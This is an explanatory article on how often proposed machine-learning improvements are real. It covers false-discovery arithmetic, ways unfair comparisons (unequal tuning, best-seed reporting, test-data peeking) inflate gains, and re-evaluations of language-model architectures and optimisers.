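# How often proposed machine-learning improvements turn out to be real

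## What is the base rate of genuine improvements, and why does it matter?

A machine-learning model is a program trained by an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers constantly propose ways to improve these models. They may rearrange the model's parts, give the training algorithm a different quantity to minimise, reword a prompt, or add a stage of training meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Any such proposed change is called an intervention, and the existing method it is compared with is called the baseline. The usual evidence for an intervention is that it scores higher than the baseline on a standard test.

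The base rate of genuine improvements is the share of all tested interventions that really do better than their baselines. It matters because a higher score can come from a real improvement or from chance, and the base rate affects which is more likely. Most reported gains are real in a field where half of the changes people try work, but most are noise if only one in fifty works, even if every experimenter is honest and competent.

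### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a team trains an image classifier with an established optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) and wants to know whether a new optimiser would produce a more accurate classifier. The numbers in this example are invented.

Both optimisers have hyperparameters, which are settings the team must choose before training starts. The best known, the learning rate, controls how far each step moves the model's internal numbers. A poor learning rate can ruin a good optimiser's results, so the team tries 20 settings for each method and keeps the best. The number of settings tried is the tuning budget, and the comparison is fair only if both methods get about the same budget. The team chooses its settings on one set of images and takes the final scores on another, the held-out set, which it has never used to choose or tune anything.

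The score also depends on a number called the seed, which determines the model's random starting values and the random order of the training examples. The team therefore trains each method with ten seeds. The baseline averages 76.0% accuracy and the new optimiser 76.4%, and the scores for each method have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the team had used only one seed per method, the new optimiser would have had a nearly one in four chance of leading by at least 0.4 points even if the two were equally good.

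A significance test puts a number on this worry. It gives the probability, p, that a lead at least as large would appear if the two methods were equally good on average. Here p is about 0.02. By convention researchers declare a gain when p falls below a threshold α, usually 0.05, and α is then the chance that an intervention with no effect passes the test. (This holds for a one-sided test, which looks only for leads by the new method. A two-sided test at the same threshold lets through half as many worthless "gains".)

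The test can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it detects one, which depends on the size of the improvement, the scatter between seeds and the number of seeds. With ten seeds per method, the power is about 0.8 if the true gain is 0.46 points, but below 0.3 if the true gain is 0.2 points.

Suppose a test comparing a new optimiser with an existing one gives p = 0.02. According to Sterne and Davey Smith's *Sifting the evidence* (2001), the most common misreading of a p-value is to take it for the probability that there is no effect, which here would mean the new optimiser has a 98% chance of being better. But the p-value is calculated by assuming that the methods are equal, so it cannot by itself give the probability that they are. Working out that probability also requires knowing how often changes of this kind work.

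### What counts as an improvement

The true effect of an intervention is its average effect over all the seeds one might have used. It may be beneficial, harmful, negligible, or exactly zero, as when a new setting switches on code that never runs. A true null is an intervention whose true effect is zero or negligible. The null share, π₀, is the share of true nulls among all interventions tested, and the base rate, π₁, is the share with a real benefit. The two add up to 1 only if no intervention is harmful.

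Proposed changes probably rarely have an effect of exactly zero, except because of programming mistakes. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, argue that effect sizes in most fields form a continuum, so effects are "true" or "false" only relative to some minimum effect of interest. The team with the optimiser might choose 0.1 points. The base rate depends on the minimum chosen, because a lower minimum reclassifies some true nulls as improvements.

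The line also complicates the meaning of α, because a negligible gain is still a gain and a large enough experiment will detect it. With 400 seeds per method, a true lead of 0.05 points would pass the team's test more than half the time. Neves and colleagues simulated a comparable problem for a well-run clinical trial, with even odds that the treatment works, 80% power and a little bias. When every effect was either absent or large, 85% of positive findings were true. When they drew the effects from a single bell curve around zero, the figure fell to 76%, because many effects then lay just below the smallest effect of interest.

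Neves and colleagues call an effect true if it is large in either direction, so a serious harm counts as a true effect. That definition needs amending here, because mistaking a harm for a gain is the worst outcome for someone deciding whether to adopt a training method. This mistake is plausible when experiments are small. With one seed per method, an optimiser that is really 0.1 points worse than the baseline would still beat it 43% of the time.

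### From the base rate to the false share

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, uses medical screening to explain the central argument. In the example, a test detects 80% of people with mild cognitive impairment and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. If 1% of the population has the condition, screening 10,000 people produces 80 correct positives and 495 mistaken ones. Although the test is fairly accurate, 86% of its positives are wrong because healthy people far outnumber those with the condition.

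Interventions can take the place of patients. Assume that none is harmful and that every true null has an effect of exactly zero. Out of N interventions, π₀N are true nulls, and a fraction α of them pass the test. The other π₁N are real improvements, and they pass at a rate equal to the power. The false share is the share of apparent improvements that are not real, so one divides the false passes by all the passes, and N cancels:

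false share = π₀α / (π₀α + π₁ × power)

For 1,000 interventions, with α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Real improvements tested | Real gains found | False gains | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 240 | 35 | 13% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

The number of false gains hardly changes from row to row. What collapses is the supply of real ones.

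The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the odds after a positive result are the prior odds multiplied by power/α, which here is 0.8/0.05, or 16. At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 1 to 49, and a positive result raises them to 16 to 49. An apparent gain is as likely to be real as not when the prior odds are 1 to 16, a base rate of about 6%.

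When experiments have low power, a larger share of the passes are false. Sterne and Davey Smith calculated that, at a base rate of 10%, the false share rises from 36% at a power of 0.8 to 47% at 0.5 and 69% at 0.2. A stricter threshold lowers it. At p < 0.001 and a power of 0.8, only about 1% of the passes would be false, and they calculated that keeping the same power at that threshold takes at most 2.8 times as much data. In the optimiser example, that would mean fewer than 30 seeds per method, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

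Even when a gain is real, results that pass a significance test overestimate it on average. Colquhoun simulated experiments with a true difference of 1.0 and a power of 0.78, and those that passed the test showed an average difference of 1.14. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because an experiment is more likely to pass when chance inflates its measured difference.

### Where the argument comes from, and its critics

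This reasoning comes from statistical work written with medicine and genetics in mind. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed that people who run many tests should limit the expected proportion of their declared discoveries that are false. Storey (2003), in *The positive false discovery rate*, showed that a modified version of this quantity is a Bayesian posterior probability, the probability that the null hypothesis is true given a positive result. For genetic studies, Wacholder, Chanock and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the probability that a positive report is false*, used the term "false positive report probability" for the probability that a statistically significant association is not real.

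Ioannidis (2005) made the argument famous a year later in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He wrote it in terms of R, the ratio of true to absent relationships among those tested in a field, and added a bias term u, the fraction of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as findings anyway. Bias matters for machine learning because the nominal α often understates the real false-positive rate. Someone who tunes the new method harder than the baseline, or reports the best seed, lets through far more than 5% of worthless interventions. The effective false-positive rate, α*, accounts for such practices and replaces α in the formula. With u at 10%, α* is 0.145. At a base rate of 10%, the 1,000 interventions would then yield 82 real gains and about 131 false ones, a false share of 61%. Ioannidis named artificial intelligence methods among his examples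 of fields at risk, as a case where the analysis is still experimental and researchers report only their best results.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but rejected Ioannidis's "proof" that most published findings are false. In his examples, only the study types he had assigned a prior of 50% or more produce findings that are more than 50% likely to be true, so in their view the conclusion is partly built into the premises. They also objected that his model treats all significant results alike, whether p = 0.04 or p = 0.001. Ioannidis (2007) replied, in his *Author's Reply*, that his equations accept any threshold, and that even without bias, most findings outside large randomised trials would probably still be less than 50% likely to be true.

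The critics are right that the lost information matters when judging one particular result. An optimiser that wins with p = 0.0001 deserves more credence than the average winner. For a large batch of results, though, the average is what we want, and the formula is sound if its inputs are accurate.

The main difficulty is estimating the formula's inputs. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called Colquhoun's base rate of 10% "wholly unrealistic" but admitted in the same passage that they had no better idea of the true value than he did. Sterne and Davey Smith had already said that their own tables were only for illustration, since nobody can know the proportion of meaningful hypotheses in a field. That may be too pessimistic, since statisticians have ways to estimate the null share from a large set of test results. Without such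 evidence, though, the formula only converts a belief about the base rate into a belief about the false share.

### A share of what?

Much confusion about base rates comes from not stating the denominator. When people ask how often new ideas work, they may mean all the ideas anyone thought of, only those tested, only those published, or only those that others went on to use. Each later group leaves out part of the one before it.

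A hypothetical research programme shows how much the answers can differ. Researchers think of 4,000 interventions, of which 160 would really help. They use their judgement to pick 1,000 for testing, including 100 of the 160 that would help. With α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8, 80 real gains and 45 false ones pass, and the researchers publish only those 125. Other teams then repeat each published comparison with new seeds, at the same α and power, and adopt whatever passes again.

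| Denominator | Number | Really better than the baseline | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas generated | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| Ideas tested | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Results published | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| Methods adopted | 66 | 64 | 97% |

A practitioner who considers only the methods in daily use could honestly report that nearly everything works, while a colleague who remembers every abandoned experiment could report that almost nothing does. Adoption is also imperfect evidence that a method works, because teams sometimes adopt methods because the code is easy to run or a famous laboratory uses them. Even when teams test a method themselves, they filter out very little if they all repeat the original comparison against the same badly tuned baseline.

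Only the base rate among ideas tested belongs in the false-share formula, and Ioannidis defined R accordingly. It is also the hardest base rate to observe, because failed tests mostly leave no public trace. Re-evaluations of published work measure a survival rate, which is the share of published gains that remain when someone repeats the comparison under equal conditions. The survival rate is evidence about the third row of the table. Estimating the second row from it also requires knowing how many failures went unreported.

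Companies that run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, face the same problem with their own archives. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, use the same formula with an assumed base rate of 30% and a power of about 0.85, and get a false share of about 12%. They also show that if a company estimates the base rate from an archive that holds only significant results, the estimate climbs towards 100% and the protection against false discoveries that depends on it disappears.

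Automation can narrow the gap between the first two rows, ideas generated and ideas tested. A person with a week of computing time tests the ideas that look most promising. In a sweep, software automatically tests a large batch of interventions against one metric. Trying one more idea takes little extra effort, so the system may test almost everything it generates. In the invented programme, the relevant base rate would then drop from 10% towards 4%, and at 4% the false share is 60%.

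Genetics provides an extreme example of a low base rate. Ioannidis described a scan of 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. With a power of 60%, a variant that just passes the 0.05 threshold has about 12 chances in 10,000 of being one of the ten. Machine-learning ideas are surely better chosen than the variants in such a scan, but running enough tests can still produce many false discoveries. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. At α = 0.05, about 100 of them would look significant even if none were true.

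## How can a method appear to beat its baseline without being better?

The figure of 100 false gains from 2,000 worthless interventions holds only if every comparison is fair. Many comparisons favor the new method for reasons unrelated to its merit, which can raise the effective false-positive rate, α*, to several times the nominal 5%.

The inventors of a new method usually run the comparisons between it and its baselines. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that such comparisons tend to favour the new method, partly because its inventors know it much better than they know the competing methods. Herrmann and colleagues do not think researchers cheat deliberately. They cite a neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets, metric and way of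 combining the results.

### Unequal tuning budgets

Suppose two optimisers are identical in all but name, and scores from both vary around the same mean μ with standard deviation σ. A single try is as likely to land below μ as above it, but the best of several tries will usually land above. If the scores follow a bell curve, then for k tries

expected best score = μ + c(k) × σ

The factor c(k) comes from the probability that all k scores fall below a given value, which is the probability for one score raised to the power k. It grows quickly at first and then slowly:

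| Tries, k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(k) | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

If a team tries 16 settings for the "new" optimiser and 4 for the baseline, the expected lead is 1.77σ − 1.03σ, or 0.74σ. With a σ of 0.4 accuracy points, as in the earlier optimiser example, that is about 0.3 points. The new optimiser also has an 80% chance of getting the top score, since all 20 tries are equally likely to be the best and 16 of them used it.

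If all the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by the luck of the seed, the lead disappears on average when the team retrains both winners with new seeds. But settings usually differ in quality too, and a search through 16 of them tends to find a better one than a search through 4. That setting stays ahead however many seeds the team runs, so more seeds won't reveal that the team has credited the optimiser with a real difference between two settings.

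To estimate the effect on the false-positive rate, suppose that the quality of the settings also has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and that the team correctly identifies the best setting it tried for each optimiser. It then trains each optimiser at that setting with ten new seeds and applies the usual test at α = 0.05. The worthless optimiser passes nearly half the time. If 10% of the proposed improvements tested were real, more than 80% of apparent gains would be false, even if the test caught every real improvement.

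Equal tuning budgets help a great deal but don't bring the rate down to 5%. If the team tries 16 settings for each optimiser, the worthless one still passes about 19% of the time, because one search may happen to find a better setting than the other. The ten seeds don't account for this, since they measure only how much results vary between training runs.

RoBERTa, a retrained version of the language model BERT, outperformed the original partly because its developers had a larger tuning budget, according to *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). Papers often report only the best result of a search, which hides how many trials it took. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed that researchers use all their trials to estimate the expected best validation score for each smaller number of trials, using the same mathematics as the table above. Publishing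 the whole curve lets readers compare two methods at the same budget.

### The best seed and the winner's curse

Choosing the best random seed can inflate a method's results just as choosing the best settings can, but it is harder to justify because a lucky seed won't help on a new problem. If a team reports the best of ten seeds for its method and a single run for the baseline, a method no better than the baseline will pass a nominal 5% significance threshold about a quarter of the time. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) simulated a reporter who publishes only the favourable results of a method with no effect, and found that the risk of a false claim grew with the number of results involved.

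*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much reporting the best of several random seeds inflates a model's score on 1,965 datasets. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For random forests, which average many randomly built decision trees, reporting the best of 5 seeds raised AUC by 0.012 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression showed no inflation, because its training reaches the same solution whatever the seed. A comparison between a random method and a deterministic one therefore favors the random method if both teams report their best run.

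Both problems are cases of the winner's curse, which affects any result chosen for its high score. Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias without removing it. Suppose the true effects of many interventions have standard deviation τ, the measurement noise has standard deviation σ, and both follow bell curves. On average, the fraction of the winner's measured lead over the typical intervention that is real is

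τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When researchers test several interventions and pick the one with the highest score, part of its lead is usually noise. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, only a fifth of the winner's measured lead is real on average. Testing more interventions tends to increase that lead but doesn't change the fraction that is real. Measuring more precisely raises the fraction, and a fresh run of the winner gives an unbiased estimate, provided that nobody discards the result and tries again.

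A method can appear better because of a lucky random seed. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), one configuration of a self-improving system for detecting medical deepfakes scored 87.0 with one seed, the highest result in the study. Two more seeds gave 76.5 and 74.5, which brought its average to 79.3, about the same as a control that did no learning. Another configuration averaged 84.0 over two seeds, 4.5 points above the control, but two seeds are weak evidence of a real gain.

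Even the direction of an effect can depend on the random seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a way of training a model on its own majority-vote answers, using the same 175 problems each time. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost 11 it could solve before. With another, it gained 19 and lost 29. A team that ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement from a change that was at best useless.

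### Weak baselines and bundled changes

Researchers often copy a baseline's score from an older paper. Training practice has usually improved since, so the copied score understates what the old method can do today. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) reviewed 107 critical surveys across machine learning and found inadequate baselines in many fields. In information retrieval, for example, one survey found that a non-neural method from 2004 was better than every neural approach developed up to 2019.

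In 2018, a collection of small training tricks raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, by four percentage points on the ImageNet benchmark. That was enough to overtake newer designs that were supposedly better. Anyone who had compared a new design with ResNet-50's old published score could have mistaken the effect of better training for the effect of the design.

A method can also appear better than it is when a paper introduces several changes at once and is named after only one of them. If a new architecture comes with longer training and better data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), and the combination gains two points, the architecture may have contributed nothing. Researchers can check by removing the changes one at a time (an ablation), or by giving the baseline the same training and augmentation. The second check is more direct because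 it shows whether the old method would have improved just as much.

### Tuning on test data

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe how their own software, Orcetra, misused its held-out test data. Orcetra tries many small models on a table of data and keeps the best. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, it beat two established competitors, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it chose its models by their test scores, while the competitors used the test data only once, at the end. It also took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

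Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins there fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer had a statistically significant lead over either competitor. The original lead over FLAML had a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁵. A p-value that small rules out luck, but not an unfair advantage that recurs on every dataset.

Peeking at the test data was the smaller fault. Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches with and without peeking on 104 datasets and found that it added 4.8 percentage points to Orcetra's win rate. They attribute most of the remaining fall in win rate to unequal computing time. On classification tasks, peeking raised accuracy by only 0.27 points on average, about a fifth of the upper bound they had calculated from the number of models tried. All the models were scored on the same test items, and an easy set of items raises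 every score together without favouring any one model. The σ in the expected-best formula should therefore include only the noise that differs between candidates. These figures come from one system and a preprint that still lacked some of its plots, so the exact split between the two faults may not hold elsewhere.

Reusing test data appears to do less harm than one might fear. Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse caused little or no overfitting on popular benchmarks such as ImageNet, or in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though most of that evidence concerns classification. Tuning budgets and computing time are probably the first things to check when looking for false gains.

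### Dependence on one codebase

Two programs that implement the same method can give different scores. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) re-examined methods for training models without revealing individual people's data. For one leading method, scores typically differ by 1–2% between versions in the programming frameworks JAX and PyTorch. Two careful teams that build on different versions can therefore disagree about whether an addition beats the published result.

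The code that calculates the score can also make a method look better than it is. Machine translation researchers use a metric called BLEU, which compares a system's output with human translations. Liao and colleagues report that unstated choices, such as whether to convert the text to lower case, can together change the score by as much as 1.8 points. The two leading systems on one translation dataset were only 0.14 points apart.

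A method can appear to improve just because the computer running the comparison is busier. When Zhang and Zhao repeated part of their original comparison to test a new feature, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 out of 131 datasets. Yet its own scores were identical on 117 of them, and it never selected the new feature. The machine was under heavier load, so the competitors, which stuck more closely to their time limits, completed less work and scored worse.

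### How much of a benchmark score is luck?

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) tested which sources of chance matter most across five tasks, including image classification, text classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied one source at a time, using 200 seeds for each, and held the others fixed. The sources included the choice of training and test examples, the model's starting values and the order of the training data. They also ran each of several hyperparameter search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

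The choice of examples caused the most variation. The starting values, which most researchers have in mind when they talk about running several seeds, generally caused less than half as much variance. The order of the data and the hyperparameter search each caused about as much as the starting values. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on these tasks.

This limits what extra seeds can achieve. If a team tunes a method once and then trains it k times, all k runs share the luck of that search, so their scores are correlated. With variance V for one run and an average correlation ρ between runs, the variance of the average is

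V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand runs are no better than ten independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they varied only the starting values, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two independent ones. When they varied everything except the tuning, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the tuning each time.

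They also proposed a rule for deciding whether method A beats method B. A team trains both methods many times in matched pairs, with the same data split and seeds for each pair where possible, and counts how often A wins. It then calculates a confidence interval for A's probability of winning. A passes if the bottom of the interval is above 0.5, so that luck is an unlikely explanation, and the top is above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. They recommend at least 29 pairs. In simulations based on the five tasks, they compared this rule with two common practices:

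| Way of deciding | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run per method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with a typical published gain as the threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Proposed rule | about 5% | about 30% |

The rule is a clear improvement, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If the settings vary as much as the runs do, the 0.74σ lead from the earlier example gives the better-tuned copy about a 70% chance of winning each pair, which will often be enough to pass with 29 pairs. The rule also builds on the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) had already shown that this test produces many false positives when one method's scores are skewed and the other's are not, and that larger samples make the problem worse. Bouthillier and colleagues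 warn that the threshold must rise when many methods compete, and that with hundreds of methods the choice of a winner is partly arbitrary.

Later work has made the noise easier to account for. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates a separate threshold for each of several tests of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. With one seed per tool, a gap in scores must exceed 0.008 on one test and 0.09 on another to be informative. Averaging over more seeds lowers both thresholds. Zhang and Zhao's method scores a single search under two rules, which isolates the effect of a flawed procedure with little extra work.

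Everyday practice has changed less. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that recent information retrieval papers still reported average scores without the variation between random seeds. Even the re-examination of private training methods, which was meant to test whether published gains were reliable, reported only three runs per experiment.

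## Which language-modelling gains survived equal tuning?

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss is low when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and a model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 60 equally likely words. Both measures are precise enough to show very small gains, and many researchers have reported them. Others have since repeated some of the comparisons behind those gains under more equal conditions, first for recurrent networks, then for the Transformers that replaced them, and most recently for optimisers.

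### The LSTM after 1,500 trials

In 2017 language models were usually still recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The standard design, the LSTM, dated from the 1990s. Two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, had better published scores. NAS, named after the neural architecture search that produced it, was the best of thousands of candidates that a program had tried.

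In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three designs with Google Vizier, software that chooses each new setting based on earlier results. The search covered the learning rate, the weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero) and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. It also covered how to divide a fixed number of parameters between the parts of the model. The search for one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

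These are the test perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small and much-used corpus. Lower is better.

| Architecture | Best earlier result at a similar size | After automated tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM, the oldest, improved by 10.7 points and the others by 3.2 and 4.3, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be noise. The LSTM's lead over the RHN is well above that. Its lead over NAS is less secure, because they tried the LSTM at three depths and NAS at only one. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, about the same as the one-layer NAS model.

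Results on a second corpus, Wikitext-2, directly show how much tuning matters. A one-layer LSTM with settings chosen on Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, and retuning lowered it to 65.9. That 10.4-point improvement is larger than the gap between the best and worst architectures after tuning (65.9 for the LSTM and 75.6 for the RHN). On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters, the larger LSTM and RHN tied and NAS was slightly behind, though the training runs were only about a tenth as long as the RHN's original ones.

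Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up somehow favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which left less to gain. At about the same time, another group published an LSTM that reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank, which supports Melis and colleagues. With equal tuning, neither the RHN nor NAS kept its claimed advantage over the LSTM, although NAS came close to matching it.

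### Fifty-one changes to the Transformer

The Transformer did displace the LSTM. It processes all the words of a passage together and uses a mechanism called attention to let each position use information from the others. Within three years of its introduction, researchers had proposed many modifications, but few came into wide use. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase at Google to find out why.

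Narang and colleagues used a baseline with 223 million parameters that closely resembled T5, an established Google model. They pretrained it on web text for 524,288 steps, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) for language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained a separate copy to translate English into German. Each variant went through the same process, and all but a few, which needed a different optimiser, used the same hyperparameters. Most variants had about as many parameters as the baseline or needed about as much computation per step. To measure the noise, they ran each variant five times for the first eighth of pretraining.

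They concluded that most modifications did not meaningfully improve results. The counts below are a new tally of their main results table, which lists 51 variants besides the baseline. The five quality measures are the final pretraining loss, the three fine-tuning scores and the translation score.

| Standard | Variants that meet it |
|---|---|
| Better score on SuperGLUE, the language-understanding test | 28 |
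| Lower final loss | 15 |
| Early loss lower by more than two of the baseline's standard deviations | 8 |
| Better on all five quality measures | 6 |
| Better on all five, with no extra parameters | 4 |

The four are GeGLU, ReGLU, SwiGLU and RMS Norm. The first three change a function inside each layer so that one set of signals scales another, and RMS Norm is a simpler way to keep the signals between layers at a steady size. The other two winners, Mixture of Experts and the Switch Transformer, have 648 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Each word passes through only a fraction of them, so the computation per step rises by just 5%, but the comparison is not equal in memory use. Of the 15 variants with a lower final loss, 8 have more parameters than the baseline.

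Only three of the six winners, GeGLU, SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer, beat the baseline on every reported measure when Narang and colleagues repeated the study with a different way of representing word order. Of the 51 changes, only GeGLU and SwiGLU won in both versions of the study without adding parameters.

The SuperGLUE results show how easily a single metric can mislead researchers. On that benchmark, 28 variants, more than half of those tested, beat the baseline, including one whose pretraining loss was clearly worse. The baseline's score came from a single fine-tuned model and was probably low by chance.

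If none of the 51 changes had any effect, about half would have finished with a lower loss than the baseline by chance, but only 15 did. On early loss, 31 were worse than the baseline by more than two standard deviations, 12 were within two and 8 were better by more than two, so the typical change hurt performance in this setting. Some of that harm was an acceptable trade-off, since 11 of the 31 have fewer parameters than the baseline and several were meant to save memory or computation.

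The 51 rows represent fewer than 51 separate proposals. Four only change the number of layers, and seven are versions of one idea, the Synthesizer, which replaces the usual attention calculation. Without the four that change only the number of layers, 14 of 47 variants have a lower final loss, which is still about 30%. The count covers mostly published methods, and ideas that their inventors abandoned may have done worse.

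Narang and colleagues noticed that many of the helpful changes came from the codebase they were using. Five of the six winners also come from papers that Noam Shazeer wrote, alone or with others, and he is an author of the re-evaluation. This doesn't make the gains false, and SwiGLU later became a standard component, but familiarity with the codebase may have helped. To check their own work, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

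### Were fixed hyperparameters unfair?

Using the same hyperparameters for every design doesn't tune them all equally well. The shared settings came from T5, a close relative of the baseline, so they probably suited the baseline better than they suited a design that needed, say, a lower learning rate.

Narang and colleagues tested this objection on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and whose inventors had reported that it beat the original Transformer. With the shared settings, its loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They then tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning-rate schedule, the model's size and other settings. Only two improved on the starting point. The better of them reached 2.265, which closed about three-fifths of the gap but was still well above the baseline.

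They also replied more generally that a truly useful change should work without careful retuning, and that if sensitivity to hyperparameters were the real problem, at least a few of the methods should have "got lucky" with the shared settings.

The first reply is reasonable for a practitioner who wants a change that works at once, but it narrows the question. The second is weak, because luck is unlikely to help much when someone has already fitted the settings to a near-copy of the baseline. It also fits poorly with the paper's own case study, in which tuning lowered the Universal Transformer's loss by 0.135. The best of the 51 variants led the baseline by only 0.055 at the same stage, so some variants that finished just behind the baseline could probably have passed it with tuning. The results are good evidence about which changes help without tuning, but they probably undercount the changes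 that would help with it.

### The same question in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with newer proposals and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified models, each with about 1.2 billion parameters, and compared their average accuracy on 12 tests. The baseline included SwiGLU, one of the modifications that had succeeded in 2021. They tested only proposals with at least one published evaluation on a model of 500 million parameters or more, which probably excluded the weakest ideas.

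The next table sets their results beside the early losses from 2021. Both columns use the baseline's standard deviation as the unit of noise.

| Compared with the baseline | Narang and colleagues, 51 variants | Zhao and colleagues, 19 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Better by more than two standard deviations | 8 (16%) | 6 (32%) |
| Within two standard deviations | 12 (24%) | 7 (37%) |
| Worse by more than two standard deviations | 31 (61%) | 6 (32%) |

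The newer proposals look better, but the evidence for each one is weaker. Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three runs of the baseline and trained most variants only once. Three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation that a worthless change has about an 11% chance of scoring more than two estimated standard deviations above the baseline. Among 19 worthless changes, about two would be expected to do so by chance.

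Only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Softpick changes the attention calculation so that positions with little relevance get a weight of exactly zero, and HybridNorm rearranges the rescaling steps within each layer. The correction treats the estimated noise as exact, which overstates the evidence for both. Softpick has better support, because its average over three seeds was 0.9 percentage points above the baseline's. But a test on those seeds gives p = 0.005, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

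On larger models, with 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds, while Softpick trained normally and stayed ahead of the baseline. Zhao and colleagues, like their predecessors, did not tune each method separately, so HybridNorm might have trained successfully with different settings.

The main measure was accuracy, because a model's accuracy can fall sharply while its loss barely changes. One variant, which replaced the usual attention calculation with a sigmoid function, finished with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 percentage points lower.

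### Optimisers and the weak AdamW baseline

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) listed more than a hundred optimisers and tested 15 popular ones on eight problems. They gave each optimiser up to 75 tuning runs and repeated its best setting with ten seeds, for 53,760 training runs in all. No optimiser was clearly best, and newer ones did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimisers with their default settings and keeping the best result worked about as well as tuning a single one.

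Only one of those eight problems involved predicting text, and the models were small. By 2025, most inventors of new optimisers for language models claimed to reach the same loss as AdamW, a refinement of Adam, with half the training.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They reported each result as a speedup over AdamW, where 1.4× means that AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training text to reach the same loss. They also varied the amount of text, from about 20 words or word pieces per parameter, a common rule of thumb, to eight times that.

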